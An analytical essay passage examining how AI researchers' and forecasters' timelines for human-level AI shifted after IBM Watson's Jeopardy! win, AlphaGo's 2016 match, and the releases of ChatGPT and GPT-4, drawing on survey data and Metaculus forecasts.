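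AI Impacts also warns that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably unusually optimistic about it. Still, one respondent thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader, an argument sceptics could later have applied to Watson.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, conducted the next survey at a conference in Oxford on January 16, 2011, and collected 35 answers, from about 41% of the participants. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machine intelligence that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of reaching that level, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%.

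Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely Watson was to win. The median answer was 64.5%, with a range of 30% to 90%. One participant claimed that Watson had already won, which the researchers attributed to confusion with a practice match. According to Ferrucci, Watson had won the real match two days earlier, but the result was still secret, so the answers are a fair record of opinion before the match.

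Watson's win was too widely expected to justify a large revision to timelines. A participant who gave both median answers would have put the chance of a Watson win at 64.5% and the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 10%. If she was certain that Watson would win given human-level AI by 2028, the win should have raised her 10% to 0.10/0.645, or 15.5%, the largest increase possible. If she gave Watson only an 80% chance even in that case, the new figure would be 0.10 × 0.80/0.645, or about 12.4%.

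Participants who expected Watson to win did not clearly expect human-level AI sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom found three correlations among the answers that survived a correction for testing so many pairs, and none involved Watson. With so few participants, though, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.56 would have survived, so the survey could have missed a moderate link. Nobody asked the same 35 people the timeline question again in March, although doing so would have been easy and very informative.

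*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the largest survey of the period, which began almost two years after the match. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, respectively.

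| Survey | Date | Answers | Ability | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and colleagues | March 2009 | 21 | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | January 2011 | 35 | Substituting for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | 170 | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |

The 50% year in the last column is a decade earlier after Watson, but some of that difference may come from the differing definitions rather than from Watson. The Oxford definition seems the hardest to meet because it required scientific creativity, which a machine could lack and still carry out most professions.

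The surveys also sampled different groups. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of the 170 answers came from participants in AGI conferences, whose median was 2040. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048. Members of the Greek AI association and a group of the 100 most cited AI authors both gave 2050, the same year as the mixed audience in Oxford before the match. The apparent shift therefore almost disappears when the AGI conference participants are excluded. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the related criticism that only the 29 respondents from the most-cited group were leading AI experts.

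The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the AGI community, which gave 2040 for the Turing test in 2009 and 2040 for most professions at the end of 2012. The questions and respondents differed somewhat, so the matching dates can't prove that Watson had no effect, but they give no sign of a large one. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to AI that could carry out most professions. Respondents could choose several, and 48% chose cognitive science, compared with 37% for faster hardware and 36% for large datasets. Aaronson's conclusion from Watson, that computing power and data had mattered most, was evidently not the consensus. The AGI-09 survey had asked a similar question before the match, and a strong majority favoured designs that integrated several approaches. But its list of approaches included neither faster hardware nor large datasets,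 so comparing the two surveys can't show whether Watson changed opinion on this point.

### What would have convinced them

From 2011, Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in the risks of AI, emailed researchers questions about its future and published their replies. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts, of whom 20 gave full numerical timelines. Their median estimates were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Later versions of the question specified AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

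The median of 2035 is earlier than in any of the three surveys, but Kruel's method left out many of the doubters, because a median of dates can't include people who gave no date. John Tromp, who studies the game of Go, expected computers to master only specialised tasks in his lifetime and refused to guess beyond that. An anonymous researcher thought the field needed a breakthrough by someone like Newton or Einstein, and that forecasting was best left to science-fiction writers.

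Watson came up in several replies. Michael Dyer, who worked on language understanding, thought that it fooled people into believing that the language problem had been solved. He explained that, given the words "Kitty Hawk" and a hint that the answer was human, Watson could find the Wright brothers by looking for names that occurred alongside both. It couldn't read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, simply listed *Jeopardy!* among the things computers now did better than people. He still gave 2050 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of AI being able to do around 80% of human jobs.

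Kruel's early interviews included a question from the Oxford survey. Was there any milestone that, once reached, would make the respondent expect human-level machine intelligence within five years? This is a useful thing to ask in advance, because it makes it harder to discount an achievement later, as the AI effect would lead one to expect. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, answered that AI had no milestones, only slow and steady progress. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, also said no, but thought that a robot able to learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment might mean that human-level AI was 20 years away. Others named a test:

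- Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, chose a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test.
- Donald Loveland, a specialist in automated reasoning, chose a "pure" learning program that won at *Jeopardy!*, followed by three question marks.
- Leo Pape, a machine-learning researcher, said he would be impressed by robots that beat professional footballers.

Robots have not beaten professional footballers, but Loveland's milestone has probably been reached in substance. Language models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, learn mostly by predicting text, without Watson's dozens of hand-designed scoring programs, and they answer Jeopardy!-style trivia very well. Nobody has staged an official rematch, so it isn't clear when Loveland's five-year period should begin. If it began with GPT-4's release, it ends in 2028.

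Finin's case is harder to settle. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to adopt a persona. Many people in 2011 would have counted that as a pass, but the AGI-09 organisers had told their respondents not to think of a five-minute test. If the 2025 experiment met Finin's condition, his answer to Kruel implied human-level AI by 2030, although he had put his own 50% date a century away.

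Most of the Oxford participants' answers have fared worse. Ten of the 24 involved animal-level intelligence or the emulation of a brain, from mice and rats up to apes. The participants who gave them apparently expected AI to advance roughly from simpler animals' intelligence to ours, but language models did not follow that path. Another answer was winning a debate in the style of the Oxford Union. SF Magazine reports that IBM's Project Debater won one of its two public debates in June 2018, then lost to the champion debater Harish Natarajan in February 2019. If the 2018 win counts, the five years ended in June 2023 without human-level AI. The participant who gave that answer probably made the same mistake as Hofstadter did with chess.

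### Watson in medicine

IBM's customers acted on what they had seen without waiting for human-level AI. Ferrucci and colleagues had named health care as a use for the technology before the match, and the day after the last broadcast IBM announced a medical project with Nuance, a speech-recognition company. Over the next two years, two leading American cancer centres, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston, began working with IBM on systems to advise doctors on treatment. Watson appealed to them because no doctor can keep up with the medical literature, and it seemed able to search all of it and find the relevant fact in three seconds.

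Choosing a cancer treatment turned out to be very different from answering a *Jeopardy!* clue. A clue has one short answer, usually stated in many texts, and IBM could use thousands of old clues to train Watson to estimate whether an answer was right. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment, patients' notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, and the outcome may not be known for years. At Sloan Kettering, doctors trained the system partly on invented cases and on their own preferences. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

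MD Anderson had already shelved its project. University of Texas auditors found that it had spent $62 million on a system that had not gone beyond pilot tests. IBM set up a Watson Health division in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for a little over $1 billion, according to press reports.

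## AlphaGo and the game of Go, 2016

After Deep Blue, people who wanted a harder test for machines usually chose Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Forecasts that gave a date for Go are easier to find than forecasts that gave one for human-level AI, and most of the Go forecasts turned out to be too late.

### What people forecast

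The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *New Scientist* in 1965 that programming a computer to play Go reasonably would be even harder than programming it to play chess, because Go's principles were more mysterious and depended more on judgement. In the summer of 1997 The New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, who thought a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. That same year John Tromp, an amateur player who later refused to give Kruel a date for human-level AI, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him by the end of 2010. He won the bet 4–0, but lost 3–1 to another program, Zen, in January 2012.

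Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, was more optimistic. In 2007 he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that engineers could build a champion Go machine within ten years using the same brute-force search. Two forecasts from 2014 also put such a machine about ten years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had recently gained about one dan, a grade of playing strength, per year, and that at this pace they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

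Later recollections fit these forecasts. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that specialists in computer games expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away, and *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes similar expectations among Go researchers outside DeepMind. Plaat also recalls that programs were stuck at strong amateur level for years, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's figure of one dan of improvement a year. I trust Bostrom's figure more because he recorded it before anyone knew the result.

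Simon's forecast for chess was thirty years too early, and Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts for Go were eight years too late. Hsu predicted the date correctly but expected a different method.

Some of the error in predictions about Go came from misjudging how much effort would go into the problem, rather than how hard the game was. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a blog post from shortly before the match, that people judging how surprising AlphaGo was should allow for its hardware and the resources behind it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue and that processors had become 100 times better, which together imply about 7,500 times the computing power. Someone who learns that a company has spent far more on Go than expected should bring the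 date for Go forward a lot, but should move the date for human-level AI only as far as money can speed that up too.

### The match and the method

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept this secret until January 27, 2016. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, still predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. They played in Seoul from March 9 to 15, and AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Anyone who had taken the January announcement seriously already had much of the evidence of AlphaGo's strength before the March match.

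Deep Blue's method of searching chess positions would not have worked for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking seven plies ahead means examining 250^7, or about 6 × 10^16, positions. At Deep Blue's speed, this would take almost ten years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that scoring the positions is also difficult. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the pattern around it.

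From 2006, programmers got around this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Plaat, who wrote game-playing programs himself, says the method upset researchers trained in minimax because it deliberately leaves moves unexamined. Most of them also considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and many master's theses had confirmed this.

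*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. The DeepMind team trained one network to predict the next move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They trained a second network on positions from self-play to estimate who would win. During a game, the first network picked out promising moves, and AlphaGo evaluated the resulting positions by combining the second network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

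AlphaGo's search was much closer to the selective search that Simon had expected from a champion chess program. Its procedure for learning from examples and practice might also work on other problems, whereas Deep Blue's hand-coded knowledge was useful only for chess.

DeepMind soon gave some evidence that it did. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. Within three days it was strong enough to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. *Scientists in silico?*, published that November, still called it weak AI because it could not play chess unless a person reprogrammed it. In December DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used one learning method to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* quotes DeepMind's chief executive,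 Demis Hassabis, as later admitting it had been "far from clear" that such a program could compete with hand-built chess engines. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game, and all three games have exact rules and a clear winner.

### The survey that began seven weeks later

Researchers answered the first AI Impacts survey between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Of the 1,634 invited, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, 352 (21%) responded. Together they gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The survey has no answers from before the match, so it can't show the match's immediate effect, but it does show what researchers believed soon afterward.

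*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reprints a survey question about the match. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. Respondents had to estimate when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The 42 people who received the question gave a 50% chance of this happening within 17.6 years, or by around the start of 2034. Across the whole survey, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so this was one of the more distant ones.

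I think the question was fair, even though it might look like the AI effect again. A program can easily play a huge number of games of Go against itself, but a robot learning to wash up can't practise on that scale, because it would break too many plates. Much human work is more like washing up than like Go, so timelines depend heavily on how much practice a program needs.

When asked which half of their career had seen faster progress, 67% of respondents chose the second and 10% the first. Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, had expected shorter timelines than in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, because almost everyone agreed that AI had progressed faster than expected. But the new dates looked, if anything, slightly later. He suggested that Müller and Bostrom's easier definition and their recruiting at AGI conferences might explain this.

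Even the earlier survey's most-cited group, the closest match to the 2016 sample, had given 2050, about a decade earlier than the 2016 respondents did. The 2016 survey's stricter definition could account for that difference. The change of definition could also have masked a large shortening of timelines after AlphaGo, but the figures can be explained without one.

Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. It is unclear whether the match, which had an enormous audience in East Asia, contributed to this gap, because no earlier survey shows how large the gap was before AlphaGo, and many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were living elsewhere by 2016.

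### Three years on

Zhang and colleagues ran their follow-up in September and October 2019, though a technical fault delayed some answers until March 2020. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and received 524 responses, of which 289 contained usable forecasts for human-level AI. They could also match the answers of 49 people to those the same people gave in 2016.

| Respondents | 50% year in 2016 | Distance | 50% year in 2019 | Distance |
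|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people each time | 2058 | 42 years | 2060 | 41 years |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 46 years | 2076 | 57 years |

Forecasts hardly differed between the separate groups surveyed in 2016 and 2019, even though the 2019 definition was somewhat easier to meet. The 49 people who answered both times, with the original wording, became more sceptical, and their 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. If they had still expected a 46-year wait, they would have said 2065, so 11 of the 14 added years reflect a longer wait. Their 10% year moved less, from 2037 to 2042, and their 90% year moved from 2105 to 2134.

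The shift toward longer timelines wasn't statistically significant, and the evidence for it looks even weaker when the two forms of the question are separated. Of the 49 researchers, 27 gave years for fixed probabilities. Their median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, or from 2063 to 2059 as a date. The other 22 gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, so the whole lengthening comes from this group. A separate test on their answers gave a p-value of 0.026, but doubling it to account for testing both groups gives 0.051, just over the usual threshold. I wouldn't conclude from this that researchers had lengthened their timelines, but the results do make a large, lasting shortening between 2016 and 2019 unlikely.

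The forecasts for narrower milestones seem to show the opposite. Zhang and colleagues compared the two different sets of respondents and found that 13 of 18 milestones now had an earlier 50% year. The date for writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2060 to 2031, and for proving publishable theorems from 2056 to 2044. These earlier dates are more striking because the new wording of the milestone questions should have made forecasts later.

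But the count of 13 depends heavily on how one combines the answers. With the 2016 survey's averaging method, only seven of the 18 come out earlier. Among the people who answered twice, eight of 18 do, though each question had between one and ten respondents, and a single person gave the bestseller forecast. The researchers also changed the periods they asked about. In 2016 they asked half the respondents for the chance of each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, and in 2019 within 1, 5 and 10. Someone who sees only short periods may well answer as if the milestone were nearer.

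The largest shifts remain credible despite these doubts. In the half of the sample whose question kept the same probabilities, the median predicted wait fell from 30 years to 15 for the bestseller, from 35 to 12.5 for the Putnam competition, and from 50 to 20 for the theorems. Each group had only 15 to 22 members, but the changes are large and all in the same direction.

### Why the novel moved and HLMI did not

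AlphaGo probably had little to do with the new date for the novel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this date reflects progress in language processing, where researchers had begun using *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. AlphaGo is more likely to have influenced the forecast for playing all Atari video games better than professional testers, since DeepMind had used related methods for Go and Atari. The 50% year for that milestone moved from late 2033 to 2024. DeepMind announced a program that met the human benchmark on those games in March 2020, months after the second survey.

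The 2016 forecasts were also inconsistent. As recalculated in 2019, they put HLMI in 2058, before the Putnam result and the bestselling novel, even though a machine that can do every task better than people can already do both. Different respondents had answered the different questions, so perhaps nobody held both views. But the milestone dates were too late to fit the HLMI date, and by 2019 they no longer were. Some of the change in the milestone dates may therefore have been a correction that had no bearing on HLMI.

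HLMI is defined as requiring every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If nine out of ten abilities are expected twenty years sooner but the slowest is not, the date for HLMI doesn't change. In 2016 respondents thought automating their own job, AI research, would take between 80 and 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Alexander wondered whether they gave such a late date because they knew the work in detail, whereas they could imagine writing a novel as just being good with words. If so, their forecast for novels rested on a vague impression that a few fluent paragraphs from a language model could easily change, while their forecast for AI research would be much harder to change.

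This would be a respectable reason for leaving HLMI forecasts unchanged, but I doubt that many respondents reasoned this way. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the dates people gave for milestones and the dates they gave for human-level AI. Apparently most researchers weren't basing their forecasts for human-level AI on their forecasts for milestones, so surprising progress in Go, or even in writing, would have given them no obvious reason to change their timelines.

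The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gave researchers no reason to think they had been too pessimistic overall.

### South Korea and China

On March 17, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. Mark Zastrow reported in *Nature* that the plan included a research institute with Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other companies. He quoted President Park Geun-hye, who linked the plan to the match by saying that the country was "ironically lucky" to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. It is less certain that the match led to the spending, because Zastrow couldn't establish how much of the money was new, and a five-year programme takes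 more than two days to design. The match may mainly have affected when the government announced the plan and how people received it.

People often call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese operation, popularized the phrase in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He says more than 280 million people in China alone watched the match with Lee Sedol, while DeepMind has usually claimed just over 200 million viewers worldwide. The comparison has some support from people closer to the government. In 2017 The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised officials on AI described the match in similar terms.

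The official documents suggest a more gradual change. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the match. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, too soon for the match to have inspired much of it. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) treats the later national plan as part of this longer series of technology policies.

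There is better evidence that AlphaGo influenced the Chinese military. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, describes seminars that officers held on what AlphaGo meant for command and strategy. Civilian authorities, however, barred live coverage within China of the May 2017 match in which AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

Two months later the State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan doesn't mention AlphaGo, though the professors' account suggests that some officials had the match in mind. Its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 concern the size of China's AI industry and the standing of its research, and it gives no date for human-level AI.

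## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nearly four months after AI Impacts finished one survey of AI researchers and ten months before it began the next. The surveys asked almost identical questions, so their forecasts can be compared, which is rare for surveys before and after a famous event. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second.

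### The chatbot and the stronger model

ChatGPT is built on a *large language model*, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. To write a reply, the model gives every possible next fragment a probability, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A model with only this training may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. OpenAI therefore paid people to write good answers and to rank answers the model had written. It trained a second network to predict the rankings, then adjusted the model to produce answers the second network scored highly.

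Little of this was new to researchers. OpenAI had described the method early in 2022, and its customers could already use closely related models. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. The big change was the number of users, which by one widely quoted estimate reached 100 million within two months. Researchers could learn how well the method worked in conversation and how much the public liked it, but neither has much bearing on when machines will be able to do every task.

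GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023, gave experts a better reason to update their timelines. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10%. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the top-10% figure was inflated because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. The improvement was still large for two models released months apart. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from more computing power and data.

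### From 2060 to 2047

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey from June 12 to August 3. It contacted about 4,300 people, a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six venues. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 replied. To keep the survey short, the team gives most questions to a random subset of respondents, so in 2023, 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 forecast full automation of labor. AI Impacts told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

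| Answered | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation of labor, 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Reports give the shift between the two surveys as either 12 or 13 years because some still use 2059, AI Impacts' 2022 figure for HLMI before it revised its code and data cleaning.

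The shift is much too large to be explained by chance in who replied. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. They used Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing averages. This suits the data because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. The p-value was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for full automation of labor. The shift also appears in both forms of the question. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, both shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

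The probabilities changed less than the dates suggest. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 answers, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. Interpolating between those points, with the wait on a logarithmic scale, gives about 60% by 2060, the year by which respondents in 2022 had given HLMI a 50% chance. The 13-year shift in the headline date therefore corresponds to an increase of roughly ten percentage points in the average respondent's probability of HLMI by 2060.

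The 50% year for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, but the same calculation gives an increase of only about six points. Many respondents are almost sure that full automation will have happened by 2100, and many others are almost sure that it won't. The average probability can therefore take decades to rise by a few points, so a small change in the answers moves the 50% year a long way.

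That may also be why this date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date stayed the same. Because 28 years of the 48-year drop reversed that increase, the date given in 2023 was only 20 years earlier than the one given in 2016.

### Testing the ChatGPT explanation

The four venues added in 2023 don't seem to explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample "where we checked". The share of respondents who had studied in Asia doesn't seem to explain it either, since even going from a sample with none of them to one made up entirely of them would bring the date forward by only about 11 years.

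Two public letters also appeared between the surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both letters were about danger, but researchers' estimates of danger did not rise between the surveys, which suggests that the letters did not persuade many of them. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The letters could still have influenced timelines by showing researchers that respected colleagues now thought advanced AI was close.

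The forecasts for narrower tasks roughly fit the idea that language models were responsible. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast to happen earlier than before and 11 later. The dates that came forward most included those for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing simple Python code. Folding laundry and assembling Lego from instructions were near the other end of the list. If forecasts had changed only because of general excitement about AI, those for physical tasks should have moved about as much as those for verbal ones. However, the date for a two-legged robot to beat people in a five-kilometre race also came forward more than most, a change that had little to do with chatbots.

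On average, forecasts for the tasks moved only one year earlier. After AlphaGo, forecasts for some narrow tasks had moved by decades while the HLMI forecast hardly changed, but this time the HLMI forecast moved much more than those for the tasks. One reason is that most task forecasts were already too near to get much earlier. If researchers in 2022 expected a task in 2027, their forecast could move at most four years earlier in 2023, unless they said machines could already do it. The same limit helps explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had a later date in 2023. Someone who had expected a task by 2021, but in 2023 did not think machines could do it, had to name a later year, however impressed they were with progress.

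Researchers' impressions of their own areas had changed much less than their timelines. The share who thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in their area than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Many respondents worked on problems that language models had barely affected, so they could have noticed little change in their own work and still concluded from GPT-4 that the field as a whole was moving faster than they had thought.

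Progress in language models is therefore the most likely cause of most of the shift. Two surveys 14 months apart can't show whether ChatGPT in particular was responsible, because everyone who answered in October 2023 had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival products. Separating their effects requires forecasts from the months between the surveys.

### The forecasts on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can give a probability distribution for the answer to a question and revise it at any time. One question, open since 2020, is when someone will announce the first general AI system. A single system would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on a broad examination of knowledge and a set of programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. This is easier than HLMI, since the system doesn't have to outperform the best people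 or cost less than they do. Most of the forecasters are also not AI researchers, so their forecasts are useful here mainly for showing when they changed.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wrote in 2025 that the forecast had fallen from 50 years to five in about four years. Max Roser of the website Our World in Data recorded a 50% year of 2040 a few days before ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues give 2039 for 2023 and 2031 for 2025. The 2039 figure comes from a literature review that the research group Epoch published in January 2023.

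| When | Nearby release | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | After GPT-3 | About 2070 |
| Late November 2022 | Days before ChatGPT | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | After ChatGPT, before GPT-4 | 2039 |
| Mid-2023 | After GPT-4 | Early 2030s |
| 2025 | | 2031 |
| July 2026 | | 2032 |

The forecast moved by about one year over the winter of 2022, after ChatGPT's release. It often drifts that much without any news, which suggests that ChatGPT was not the decisive event. Roser noted that forecasters had already shortened their timelines considerably over the spring and summer of 2022, when Google presented its language model PaLM and DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. The next big fall followed GPT-4.

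This makes sense if the forecasters were following the technology closely. They had seen what language models could do before the public did, so they learned less from a popular chatbot than from a model that was much better than the last one. AI researchers should have been at least as well informed, but those who answered AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 gave 2060, even though they too could have seen PaLM and Gato. Perhaps many researchers outside the language field hadn't followed these models until ChatGPT became famous. In that case, ChatGPT would have influenced their timelines by drawing their attention to evidence that already existed. This is a guess, because nobody surveyed researchers in January 2023.

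Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed a date of October 2032 on July 26, 2026, compared with 2031 the year before. The wait was roughly six years both times, so the later date doesn't mean that forecasters had become more sceptical. Someone who thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year would have moved the date back by about as much without learning anything. But someone who thought AI was on a fixed schedule would have kept to 2031, so by that standard progress had been slightly disappointing.

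The model car requirement may be part of the reason. Language models have made the examination and the programming problems look easy, but the Turing test and the car remain, and a better chatbot doesn't help much with assembling small parts. As with HLMI, the date depends on whichever requirement is met last, so further progress on those that are nearly met can't bring it much closer.

### The survey of December 2024

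AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the one for full automation of labor had moved 18 years earlier, to 2098.

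The 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the first and second surveys and another five years earlier between the second and third, with about 14 months between surveys each time. The continued movement suggests that the 2023 shift was more than a passing enthusiasm for chatbots, since the dates should then have moved later again once the novelty wore off. The second shift may also have had its own causes, such as OpenAI's release by the end of 2024 of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

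The comparison is a little less secure because the response rate had fallen to 10% and because AI Impacts believes the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. Those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants. If their researchers have shorter timelines than academics do, the 2042 result would be too late, and the real shift since 2023 may have been larger.

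### Tasks and occupations

The two 2024 results are 56 years apart. This is the smallest gap in the series, but it is still very strange, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from something about the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them.

AI Impacts' method of averaging the answers affects how the gap between HLMI and full automation of labor looks from year to year, but it doesn't create the gap, which also appears in the raw answers. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation of labor. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

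One explanation that Grace and colleagues consider is that respondents forecasting full automation may have allowed for wars and other catastrophes, because only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. Disruption alone could produce that difference only if researchers thought it had around an 80% chance of happening.

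Some respondents quite likely forecast when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. The word "surgeon" brings to mind hospitals, regulators and patients' fears, while "task" suggests something one could test in a laboratory. Others may have thought of tasks as things done on a computer and remembered physical work only when the survey mentioned occupations.

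The order of the questions probably matters too. Before answering the labor question, respondents had to give dates for particular jobs and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They weren't asked to do this before the HLMI question. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will find it difficult to give an early date for automating all jobs. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91) and the sciences (77). Since so many respondents chose desk jobs like their own, forgetting about physical work can't be the whole explanation.

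AI Impacts could test the last explanation by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they forecast HLMI. If their dates moved toward those for full automation of labor, the usual HLMI date would be partly due to respondents not thinking of difficult cases. Until someone tries this, the direction of change is a safer guide than either date. The two measures moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, but both moved substantially earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

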